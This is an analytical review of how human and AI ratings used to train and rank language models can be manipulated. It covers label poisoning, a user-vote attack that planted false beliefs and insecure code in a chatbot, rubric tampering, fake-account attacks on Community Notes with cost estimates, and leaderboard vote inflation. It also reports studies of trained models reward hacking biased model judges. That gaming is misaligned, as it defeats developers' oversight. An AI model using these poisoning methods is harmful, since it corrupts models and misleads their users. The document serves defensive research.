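In the second row, all three methods also penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. The defense removes most of the damage if the attacker picks exactly the comparisons the defense deletes, but it helps only a little against an attacker with a particular target. It could even make things worse, because if all the deleted labels were honest, the 48,000 false ones would rise from 30% of the data to 43%.

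The defense also discards honest ratings. In tests on three datasets, versions with the extra penalty beat standard DPO when 20% to 30% of labels were false, but at smaller shares the harm from losing honest ratings could outweigh the benefit. The developer must also set an upper limit on the number of false labels in advance, and the guarantee doesn't hold if that limit is too low. The main experiments used a simple model with 384 numerical features, so the results may not apply to a full language model.

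Yang and colleagues tested random errors and malicious flipping, but none of their false labels came from a rater trying to get a particular verdict. A strategic rater lies only when an honest rating would lead to a result they don't want, so their false labels may follow a different pattern from random errors or malicious flipping.

### Votes from ordinary users

An attacker may not need access to a company's dataset if the company trains on its users' votes. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what one user could achieve by choosing prompts and voting on a chatbot's answers. They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on a mix of 1,800 ordinary ratings and 200 that favored false claims about a made-up animal.

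When asked to choose between a true and a false statement about the animal, the original model picked the false one 5% of the time. After training, it did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on how the attacker worded the prompts. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only such scores could miss the change.

Adding honest ratings gave little protection. With false financial news, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time when the training data contained no false ratings, and 73% of the time when it contained 100 false ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of false ratings matters more than their share. They suggest that false ratings all push the model in one direction, and that honest ratings about other subjects don't counteract them.

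Calculations about voting panels don't cover this danger, because they assume that every rater judges the same question. In a panel of 101, each false vote is counted alongside honest votes on that question. But most chatbot users will never ask about an obscure animal or a minor company, so the attacker may cast the only votes on such a topic. The attacker then wins under either voting rule, so it no longer matters that verdict-based voting works better than premise-based voting when raters care about outcomes.

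The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answers. At ordinary volumes, the false claims about the animal and the financial news did not appear. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were false, only 16% of answers contained the false content. Insecure code was an exception and appeared in 60% of answers after only 200 false ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier for a model to learn to prefer something it already knows how to do than to accept a new fact. They tested no defenses, and commercial developers may already filter out such ratings.

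One way to avoid manipulated ratings is to train without ratings. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that when a fixed rule checks each answer automatically, the training data contains no preference labels for an attacker to corrupt. This works for mathematics problems with known solutions, but not for judging a request's purpose.

### Checking which users pay attention

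A developer who wants to use public ratings can try to remove the unreliable ones. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing each user one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Attentive users will usually prefer the stronger model's response, while careless users will pick it about half the time. In their model, the chance that a user picks it is

½ + η(μ − ½),

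where μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick it, and η measures the user's attentiveness from 0 to 1. An algorithm estimates η from the user's past choices, and the developer keeps only the ratings of attentive users. Cai and Li report that models trained on the filtered ratings were better aligned.

The method needs a fairly long record for each user. Suppose μ is 70% and the developer keeps users who pick the stronger model's response in at least 30 of 50 comparisons. By an original calculation, about 10% of users who click at random would pass and about 5% of fully attentive users would fail.

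Cai and Li designed the filter for random error. It would also catch someone who reversed every label, because that person would pick the stronger response only 30% of the time. But a marketer who reversed one label in 20 would still pick the stronger response 68% of the time and would almost certainly pass. A strategic rater has to pay attention to lie usefully, so an attentiveness test that removes careless raters can give the strategic rater's answers more influence.

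### False answers on rubrics

Rubrics offer another way to look for false ratings, since the answers on different criteria should be consistent with each other. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), Yazdani, Souri and colleagues treat the criteria like exam questions. Each criterion has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which measures how sharply the criterion separates good responses from bad ones. A response of quality *z* meets the criterion with probability Φ(a(z − b)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reward is an estimate of *z* from the whole pattern of answers instead of a sum of points.

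The other answers predict each answer only moderately well, so a false one may not stand out. When the researchers hid one answer and estimated it from the rest, the method ranked a response that met the criterion above one that didn't 65.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer who flagged every surprising answer would therefore flag many honest ones. The check would also miss a rater who lowered every answer together, since that pattern looks like an honest judgment of a poor response.

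This kind of scoring also changes which lies matter most. Changing a yes to a no moves the estimate most when the response was nearly certain to meet the criterion. If two criteria have equal discrimination, the initial pull on the estimate is about 1.5 times as strong for one with a 98% chance of a yes as for one with a 50% chance. Raters who wanted to lower a good response's score would do the most damage by denying that it met an easy criterion, though that lie would also be the easiest to catch.

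Attackers could instead change the rubric. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) studies edits to a rubric's wording that shift a model judge's preferences while the judge still passes its benchmark tests. A model trained on the judge's labels learns the shifted preferences, which can change its behavior even on subjects the attacker did not target. Honest judging does not prevent this, because the rubric itself has been corrupted.

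The model in training may exploit the judge's weaknesses even if nobody tampers with the rubric or the answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a model judge known biases to see when the trained model began to exploit them. They also tried using an AI agent to detect that moment from the training logs. The biases in this study imitated the natural faults of model judges, but a similar setup could show what happens when a human rater's bias enters a grader.

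*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case that compares judging by reasons with judging overall. A judge with a rubric preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without a rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. Criteria that rewarded a response for including something carried 90.2% of the rubric's weight. The trained model included more of what the criteria rewarded, but its answers became less concise and less accurate. Judging by reasons was clearly easier to game in this case, but the model could game it only because the rubric was incomplete, whereas a dishonest rater can cause trouble even with a perfect rubric.

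### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to give the same manipulators both a premise-based form and a verdict-based form and compare the results. An and Du count robustness to strategic manipulation among the open problems in this field. The existing studies each lack something that the comparison needs:

| Study | Source of false answers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Le Quement and Marcin | Strategic misreporting | Votes on premises |
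| Bonnefon | None | A chance to misreport |
| Yang and colleagues | Random error and malicious flipping | Ratings of reasons |
| Hillel and colleagues | Malicious ratings | Ratings of reasons |
| Cai and Li | Random error | Dishonest raters and ratings of reasons |
| Wang and colleagues | A biased model judge | Human raters |

An experiment that filled the gap could work as follows:

1. Researchers choose requests for which experts have already settled both premises. For each request, every participant privately gets a short file of evidence on each premise, which points to the right answer 70% of the time. The researchers then know what an honest ballot would say.
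2. Each participant judges some requests on a premise-based form and others on a verdict-based form, in random order. Panels have three or eleven members, and the policy is to answer only if both premises hold.
3. One group earns a bonus when the panel's verdict is correct. A second earns it when the verdict matches the one their own evidence supports, which makes them outcome-oriented. The remaining two groups are interested raters, who earn it when the panel refuses or when it answers.
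4. The researchers train identical models on the verdicts from each form and count harmful answers and needless refusals on new requests.

The theorems predict that outcome-oriented participants will lie on the premise-based form but not on the verdict-based one. They also predict that participants who want the model to answer will need fewer allies on the premise-based form than on the verdict-based one, while those who want a refusal will need at least as many. But the theorems can't predict whether people find it easier to lie about a reason than about a verdict. Someone who would never call a safe request dangerous might be willing to claim to doubt its purpose. If so, people would lie more on the premise-based form than the incentives alone suggest.

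The experiment would need about 150 people in each of two separate groups to have an 80% chance of distinguishing lying rates of 10.2% and 21.9%, the lowest and highest in Bonn. Comparing each person's behavior on both forms could reduce that number. Measuring the effect on panel verdicts would take more people, because each panel produces only one verdict per request.

The researchers would also have to decide how much to tell participants. People lie less when they know that someone can check, so participants who realize that the researchers have seen their evidence may be more honest than real raters. In some sessions, participants could draw their files from a shuffled pile, out of the researchers' sight. The researchers could then estimate how often a group lied without being able to tell who lied, as in the die-rolling studies.

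## Coordinated rating on Community Notes and public AI leaderboards

No one appears to have run that experiment, but volunteers already give both verdicts and reasons on Community Notes, where many raters care about the result. They write short corrections, called notes, to posts on X (formerly Twitter) and rate each other's notes. X shows a note under a post only if enough raters with different points of view find it helpful. Volunteers choose which notes to rate, and some have a political stake in whether a note appears. X publishes the ratings and the code that combines them, so researchers can measure how easily someone could manipulate Community Notes.

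X launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. To join, people needed six months of activity on the platform, a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). An early version used a simple majority threshold, which a large enough group could meet alone. X replaced it with a "bridging" formula based on agreement between people who usually disagree. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues report in *Gaming Consensus* (2026) that Meta uses the same kind of formula and that TikTok and Google run similar schemes.

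### How ratings become a score

A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The formula predicts the rating that rater *u* gives to note *n*:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, about 0.17.
- iᵤ is the leniency of rater *u*, compared with other raters.
- fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint, a position on a single scale that usually corresponds to political orientation.
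- fₙ measures how strongly the note appeals to one end of that scale.
- iₙ is the note's helpfulness score, the support that the other terms don't explain.

The software estimates all these numbers from the ratings, without any information about the raters' politics. It minimizes the squared prediction errors while penalizing large values. The penalty on μ, iᵤ and iₙ is five times the penalty on the viewpoint terms, so the software attributes support to a shared viewpoint where possible. A note qualifies if iₙ is above 0.40. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, add a second condition, that fₙ must lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

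The table gives a simplified original calculation for three notes with 40 ratings each. Every rater has average leniency and a fixed viewpoint of either 0.5 or −0.5.

| | Helpful ratings at 0.5 | Helpful ratings at −0.5 | Overall support | Helpfulness score | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 13 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 65% | 0.42 | Yes |
| Note B | 30 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 75% | 0.31 | No |
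| Note C | 40 of 40 | No raters | 100% | 0.35 | No |

Note A has the least support but is the only one to qualify, because its support comes equally from both sides. A crowd of like-minded raters therefore can't get a note published by voting for it together.

However, the formula has neither of the properties that Dietrich and List's Theorem 1 requires for protection against manipulation. It violates independence because a note's score depends on its raters' viewpoints, which are calculated from their ratings of other notes. A rater can therefore gain influence over one note by misreporting their judgments of others, much as Rater 3 changed the verdict by lying about a premise.

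It also violates monotonicity, since Selvam and colleagues prove that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. If ten raters at −0.5 all call a note helpful, its score is 0.35 in the simplified calculation. An eleventh rater at −1 raises the score to 0.41 by calling the note helpful, but to 0.58 by calling it unhelpful. The unhelpful rating makes the note seem less appealing to that end of the scale, so the formula attributes more of its support to helpfulness. X would stop this particular trick because it requires at least four helpful ratings from each side before it shows a note.

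### Reasons that can block a note

Raters also select tags to explain their ratings, such as that a note addresses the claim directly, cites good sources, or is biased, speculative or unnecessary. According to Selvam and colleagues, these tags don't enter the rating formula, but X uses them in separate checks for inaccurate or abusive notes. One of these checks, a diligence score, can keep a note hidden because of problems with its sources or accuracy.

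In simplified form, X shows a note only if its overall ratings are high enough and the reasons raters tag don't disqualify it. The tags therefore act as a premise-based veto. Enough objections to a note's accuracy can block it, but praise for its accuracy can't get it published if its overall ratings are too low.

Unlike premise-based voting, Community Notes keeps the verdict ratings and adds the premises as a second test. A note must pass both tests to appear, so the added test doesn't make it easier to force approval of a false note, but it does give raters another way to hide an accurate one. A developer who mainly fears harmful answers could copy this design, though it would also give people who want needless refusals a second way to get them.

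Tags can also delay a note. In a March 2025 update to its documentation, X describes a statistical model that predicts whether a note will soon lose its helpful status. The model uses the proportions of different tags, bursts of ratings, and ratings of other notes on the same post. Every qualifying note waits at least 30 minutes, and an unfavorable prediction can extend the wait to 180 minutes. The rating formula still determines the note's final status. In principle, raters could use false tags to prolong the wait while the post spreads, though X's documentation doesn't show how many false tags that would take.

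### How a good record can hide false ratings

X tries to limit manipulation by giving more influence to reliable raters. According to its *contributor scores* page, X favors people who are good at identifying which notes people with different points of view will find helpful. Truong and colleagues report that the software ignores raters whose ratings match the final status of notes less than two thirds of the time.

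This filter has the same weakness as Hao and Duan's scheme, since an interested rater can save false ratings for the notes they care about. Someone with 300 ratings could misreport 100 times and still meet the two-thirds requirement if the other 200 matched the result.

Under the rules in a 2024 copy of the page, a rating normally counts toward a rater's record only if it comes before the note first receives a final status, but later ratings still affect whether the note stays visible. People who vote a note down only after it appears therefore risk little damage to their records, unless the note later moves from "helpful" to "not helpful". Campaigns against notes also tend to begin after the notes appear, because their organizers respond to corrections they can see.

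### Simulating dishonest raters

Nobody knows which real raters are honest, so Truong and colleagues simulated 10,750 raters, 20,000 notes and about 1.84 million ratings. They matched the number of ratings per note and per rater to X's public data, and assigned every note a true helpfulness and a true bias. Then they ran X's open-source code on the ratings and compared its decisions with the correct ones.

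When 2,000 honest raters each judged all of 2,000 notes, the software failed to publish 1.3% of the helpful notes. With a realistic number of ratings, it missed roughly 30% to 40% of them, even in the baseline case where raters were honest and unpolarized.

The researchers then added raters who rated unhelpful notes honestly but reversed their ratings of helpful ones. When about 12% of raters did this every time, the system published only unhelpful notes, even though these raters didn't coordinate.

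The collapse was sudden because of the filter that removes unreliable raters. When there were few dishonest raters, their ratings seldom matched the final results, so the filter removed most of these raters. Once their share passed about 12%, they changed so many results that their ratings began to look reliable, and the filter stopped removing them.

A second group of dishonest raters reversed their ratings only for helpful notes with a particular bias. When they made up about 20% of all raters, the system published none of the helpful notes they targeted. The share of targeted notes that appeared fell from about 20% to 1%, while other notes were largely unaffected. Suppressing 90% of the targeted helpful notes took between 5% and 19% of raters, depending on how polarized the honest raters were and which notes they chose to rate. Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden drop in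 published notes from one side, although the software often misclassifies which side a note is on.

These percentages apply to a campaign against a whole category of notes, not to hiding a single note. The public data that Truong and colleagues used included about 1.15 million raters, so 12% would be roughly 138,000 people and 5% about 58,000. A small group can instead target a few notes that have few ratings.

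The simulation also leaves out some of X's defenses. Its artificial raters gave scores without selecting reasons, so it doesn't test whether checks based on those reasons, called tags, would help. A tag-based veto could make a suppression campaign more effective, because dishonest raters could add false objections to their low ratings.

### Manufacturing agreement with a few accounts

Selvam and colleagues studied the opposite aim, getting a poor note published. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at xAI, and a fifth had interned there. The team had access to people who understood the production system, but also had an interest in how the public saw its weaknesses.

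Their attack exploits the formula's failure of independence and has two phases:

1. The attacker creates accounts and gives each one a political history. To place an account at a chosen viewpoint, the attacker rates old notes as a person with that viewpoint would.
2. Once the accounts appear to disagree with each other, they all call the target note helpful. The formula treats their agreement as support from different sides.

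The first phase requires predicting how the formula will score a note, and the researchers trained a small neural network to do this from the note's text alone. In a simulation, 100 false accounts each rated 100 randomly chosen notes and ended up with viewpoints spread from −0.4 to 0.4.

They then calculated how many additional ratings would push real notes over the threshold. The calculation covered notes less than two weeks old, because X locks the status of older notes. The table shows the share of notes that needed fewer than ten ratings:

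| Notes with a helpfulness score below | Viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the "not helpful" threshold) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the median) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (the "helpful" threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's main figure of 10.7% applies if an attacker can create accounts with viewpoints as extreme as those of real raters. With the viewpoints the simulated accounts actually reached, the figure is 7.0%. The attack failed on the worst notes in both cases, so it mostly threatens notes that already have some support. Selvam and colleagues add that the same method works in reverse to hide a note.

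They estimate that pushing one note over the threshold with ten ratings would cost about $30.50. Nearly all of this pays for ten phone plans at $3 a month, since X requires a verified phone number for each account. The remaining 50 cents or so pays for casting the votes.

Their calculation covers only the rating formula. The production system also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and uses reason tags to find inaccurate notes. A published note also attracts new ratings, which may bring its score back down. But a more skilled attacker might need fewer ratings than the researchers estimated, for instance by choosing which old notes to rate rather than picking them at random.

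X has since added a defense against this attack. The software now calculates a second score from ratings that X requested from contributors, and blocks a note if the two scores differ too much. An attacker can create accounts but can't easily control which ones X asks. If X sampled 1% of contributors, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, which would raise the cost of manipulating one note to roughly $3,000. That would deter a hobbyist, but perhaps not a political campaign or a company protecting a product.

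AI model developers could use the same defense. If they let users rate any answer they like, they could also ask randomly chosen users about some of the same answers and investigate large differences between the two sets of ratings. This wouldn't correct a bias that most users share, but a small group would find it harder to choose its targets.

### Campaigns to hide corrections

People have organized against real notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *Get Noted* (2025) describes the Telegram channel Shadow of Ezra, which has more than 160,000 subscribers. In March 2025, the channel's owner posted on X that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. A note disputing the claim reached helpful status about three hours after it was proposed. The channel then asked its subscribers to rate the note "not helpful", and about a day later the note lost its status.

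Reporters found at least twenty other cases in which this channel or another, called The General, asked followers to vote against notes on their posts. The requests are strong evidence of coordination because they specified which rating to give. They don't prove that the coordination worked, since the reporters couldn't tell how many subscribers took part, and notes often lose their status without an organized campaign.

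Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found a smaller group active during the 2024 UK general election. Five accounts tried to remove corrections from 84 posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and others connected to the Conservative Party. They rated 97% of the corrective notes on these posts unfavorably and wrote their own notes, sometimes in identical words, arguing that the posts needed no correction.

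Notes on the 84 posts disappeared more often than usual. But the campaign didn't remove every note it targeted, and some of its objections were justified. Nobody established who ran the accounts. Indicator says the campaign may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes.

If five accounts did change the outcome, the 5% to 20% figure from the simulations is a poor guide to how many accounts a focused campaign needs. A note that barely qualifies can lose its status after a few unfavorable ratings, no matter how many honest raters are active elsewhere on the platform.

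### Honest disagreement can look like manipulation

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) tracked 43,782 notes that had appeared under posts and found that 30.2% later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Notes on health and politics were more likely to disappear, as were notes on posts by accounts with many followers.

Publishing a note changed how people rated it. The number of ratings immediately rose by 39.3% on average, with a rise of 89.5% for notes that later disappeared and 17.3% for those that stayed. Raters who had usually agreed with the note's author rated it more favorably after publication, while those who had usually disagreed rated it less favorably.

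The second group supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in the eight hours around publication. But when the researchers reran the software without that group's ratings, the scores of notes that had disappeared rose the most. A small group can have this much influence because the formula rewards support from different sides, so an unfavorable rating from the opposing side lowers a note's score especially sharply.

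Chuai and colleagues think that ideological or strategic rating explains the pattern better than poor note quality does, but they acknowledge that their data can't separate personal bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation. A rater who sincerely finds a note misleading leaves the same record as one who votes against it to protect a politician.

The Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026 shows how hard it is to see the difference. An automated news feed updated some candidates' totals a minute before Spencer Pratt's, and posts on X falsely claimed that he had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. According to *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, people and AI systems wrote 51 notes that correctly explained the delay. None appeared, although the posts had about 25 million views.

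Most of these notes received plenty of ratings, but the two sides didn't agree. The article argues that party-line disagreement can become a veto on a basic fact. The formula gives each side some of the power that a unanimity rule gives each rater. This protects people from one-sided notes, but it also lets one side block a true statement without fake accounts, secret coordination or even dishonesty.

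Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, warns that community notes rely on independent raters who judge in good faith. It advised Meta not to introduce them in countries with a history of coordinated disinformation networks. In comments quoted in The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match*, the board also warned that AI could worsen the problem by making large numbers of accounts easier to run.

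### When human raters judge notes written by AI

Since late 2025, X has let outside developers submit AI-written notes. Volunteers rate these on the same form as human-written notes, giving a verdict and selecting reasons. Community Notes has therefore become a large public system for rating AI output, and its raters know that their ratings decide what others see.

In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, the R Street Institute, a public policy research organization, found 24 active AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026. These accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total, and volunteers rated those notes about 1.72 million times.

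| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all notes shown to users | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Share shown among notes with a final decision | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings collected per note shown | 304 | 908 |
| Unfavorable ratings that called the note unnecessary | 50.6% | 42.4% |

X also showed a larger share of AI notes than of human notes on political subjects (15.8% compared with 5.7%). The figures in the second row leave out notes that stalled when only one side supported them, so they are less impressive than they look. AI developers can choose which posts their systems respond to, so the comparison doesn't show that an AI system would write a better note than a person about the same post.

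When explaining their verdicts, raters were less likely to call AI notes biased or speculative, but more likely to call them unnecessary. Some rejected notes were accurate but corrected a joke. A developer who saw only the verdicts might try to make these notes more accurate, when the system needed to recognize humor.

R Street's data don't show whether any developer trains a model on the ratings. The ratings are public, so a developer technically could, though X's developer terms forbid outsiders from training models on the text of notes. But ratings can change an AI writer's behavior without any training.

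One way is through the people who build the systems. R Street quotes a developer who thought his first version was "showing far too many mediocre/bad notes". He added a stronger filter for satire and rhetorical questions, and the system's performance improved.

X also limits how many notes a writer can submit if too few achieve helpful status. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, by the developer of an AI system for election rumors, describes how this limit affected the system. Its notes on disputed political claims seldom achieved that status, so the developer had it write about health as well to increase its output. Its notes on harmless topics such as body odor did well, but those on the safety of COVID vaccines met a hostile reception.

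Raters in this case changed what an AI system wrote about, perhaps unintentionally, even though nobody reported using their ratings as training data. A group that wanted fewer AI notes about vaccines could try voting against all of them, because each failed note would make the subject less attractive to developers who need to protect their quotas.

Training on the ratings could strengthen this effect. A model rewarded for the final helpfulness score would learn on which subjects one side tends to veto notes, and might avoid those subjects or word its notes too cautiously to be useful. A developer could reduce this danger by comparing each note only with others on the same subject, so that the model earned no reward for choosing easier subjects.

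The writers could also become a source of manipulation. AI accounts produced 13.9% of the notes shown during R Street's study, and X had not published their operators' names. R Street warns that a few productive operators could introduce a consistent slant. An operator who also controlled some of the raters would influence both the writing and the judging, although the bridging formula and the checks for coordinated accounts would make this harder.

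### Votes on public AI leaderboards

On public leaderboards, a visitor usually enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one without giving reasons. The site ranks the models by scores fitted to the votes, typically with the Bradley–Terry formula that developers also use for reward models. Selvam and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Huang and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, on how strategic voting can inflate a model's rank.

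Asking only for a verdict doesn't protect a leaderboard from raters who care about which model wins. Someone who favors a particular company's model can vote for it every time.

An original calculation shows roughly how many votes this might take. Suppose a model has won half of 3,000 comparisons against equally strong opponents. On the scale used for chess ratings, a ten-point lead means winning 51.4% of comparisons. An attacker who added 89 votes for the model could raise its score by ten points, which might be enough to overtake a close rival. If the model already had 30,000 comparisons, the attacker would need 889 votes.

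The calculation assumes that the attacker can tell which answer came from the favored model. Since the site hides the names, the attacker has to recognize the model's style or ask a question that prompts an answer identifying it. The attacker also has to wait for the model to appear. If the site picks two of 100 models at random each time, a given model appears in one comparison out of 50 on average, so casting 89 useful votes would take about 4,450 comparisons.

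Random pairing makes manipulation harder, as random sampling does on Community Notes, because attackers can't choose exactly what they rate. A site could make it harder still by limiting how often each person votes. The site could also check whether some accounts favor one model far more than other visitors do, although a patient attacker could hide this by voting honestly whenever the favored model was absent.

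New models are the easiest to promote because they have the fewest votes. They also attract the most attention, and people may choose a model before its score has settled. A site could reduce this risk by waiting for more votes before it publishes a rank, as X delays notes that seem likely to lose their status.

A false vote on a leaderboard misleads the people who read the ranking, but it changes a model's behavior only if a developer acts on it, for example by training on the votes or releasing whichever version ranks higher. The experiments by Hillel and colleagues suggest that training is the greater danger, and an attacker who exploits it doesn't need to affect the ranking.

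Leaderboards could also ask for reasons, such as whether each answer was accurate and whether it was clear. Visitors would then give more useful feedback, but an attacker who recognized the favored model would praise it on every question. If the site ranked models by their overall votes and used the reasons only to study the models, false reasons wouldn't affect the ranking.

### Looking for false reasons

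None of these investigations documents a rater who gave a false reason in order to change how an AI model behaves. The Telegram channels asked followers for the verdict that a note was unhelpful, but didn't tell them which reasons to select. The five accounts in the British election came closer, because they repeatedly claimed that posts needed no correction, which is a judgment about a premise. But they were trying to protect politicians' posts, and this was in 2024, before X allowed AI to write notes.

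The developer of the election system reported the closest case involving AI. Raters of AI-written notes often voted against well-established facts that were inconvenient for their side, and sometimes claimed that a note only expressed an opinion. If they were insincere, they were misreporting a premise to keep the note hidden. But the developer couldn't tell what they believed, and some people may sincerely see a fact they dislike as an opinion.

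Researchers could look for stronger evidence in X's public data, which include the reasons that raters select. They could start with notes that official records have confirmed, such as the 51 correct notes about the Los Angeles count. They could then measure how often raters on each side called these notes incorrect or speculative, and how often the same raters said this about accurate notes on neutral subjects.

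A large difference would show that politics affects the reasons people give, but not that they are lying. The timing of the objections could help distinguish lying from sincere belief. If raters who had seldom questioned the accuracy of notes suddenly began to do so after a Telegram channel asked them to vote against one, it would be much more likely that they were deliberately misreporting than that their beliefs had changed.
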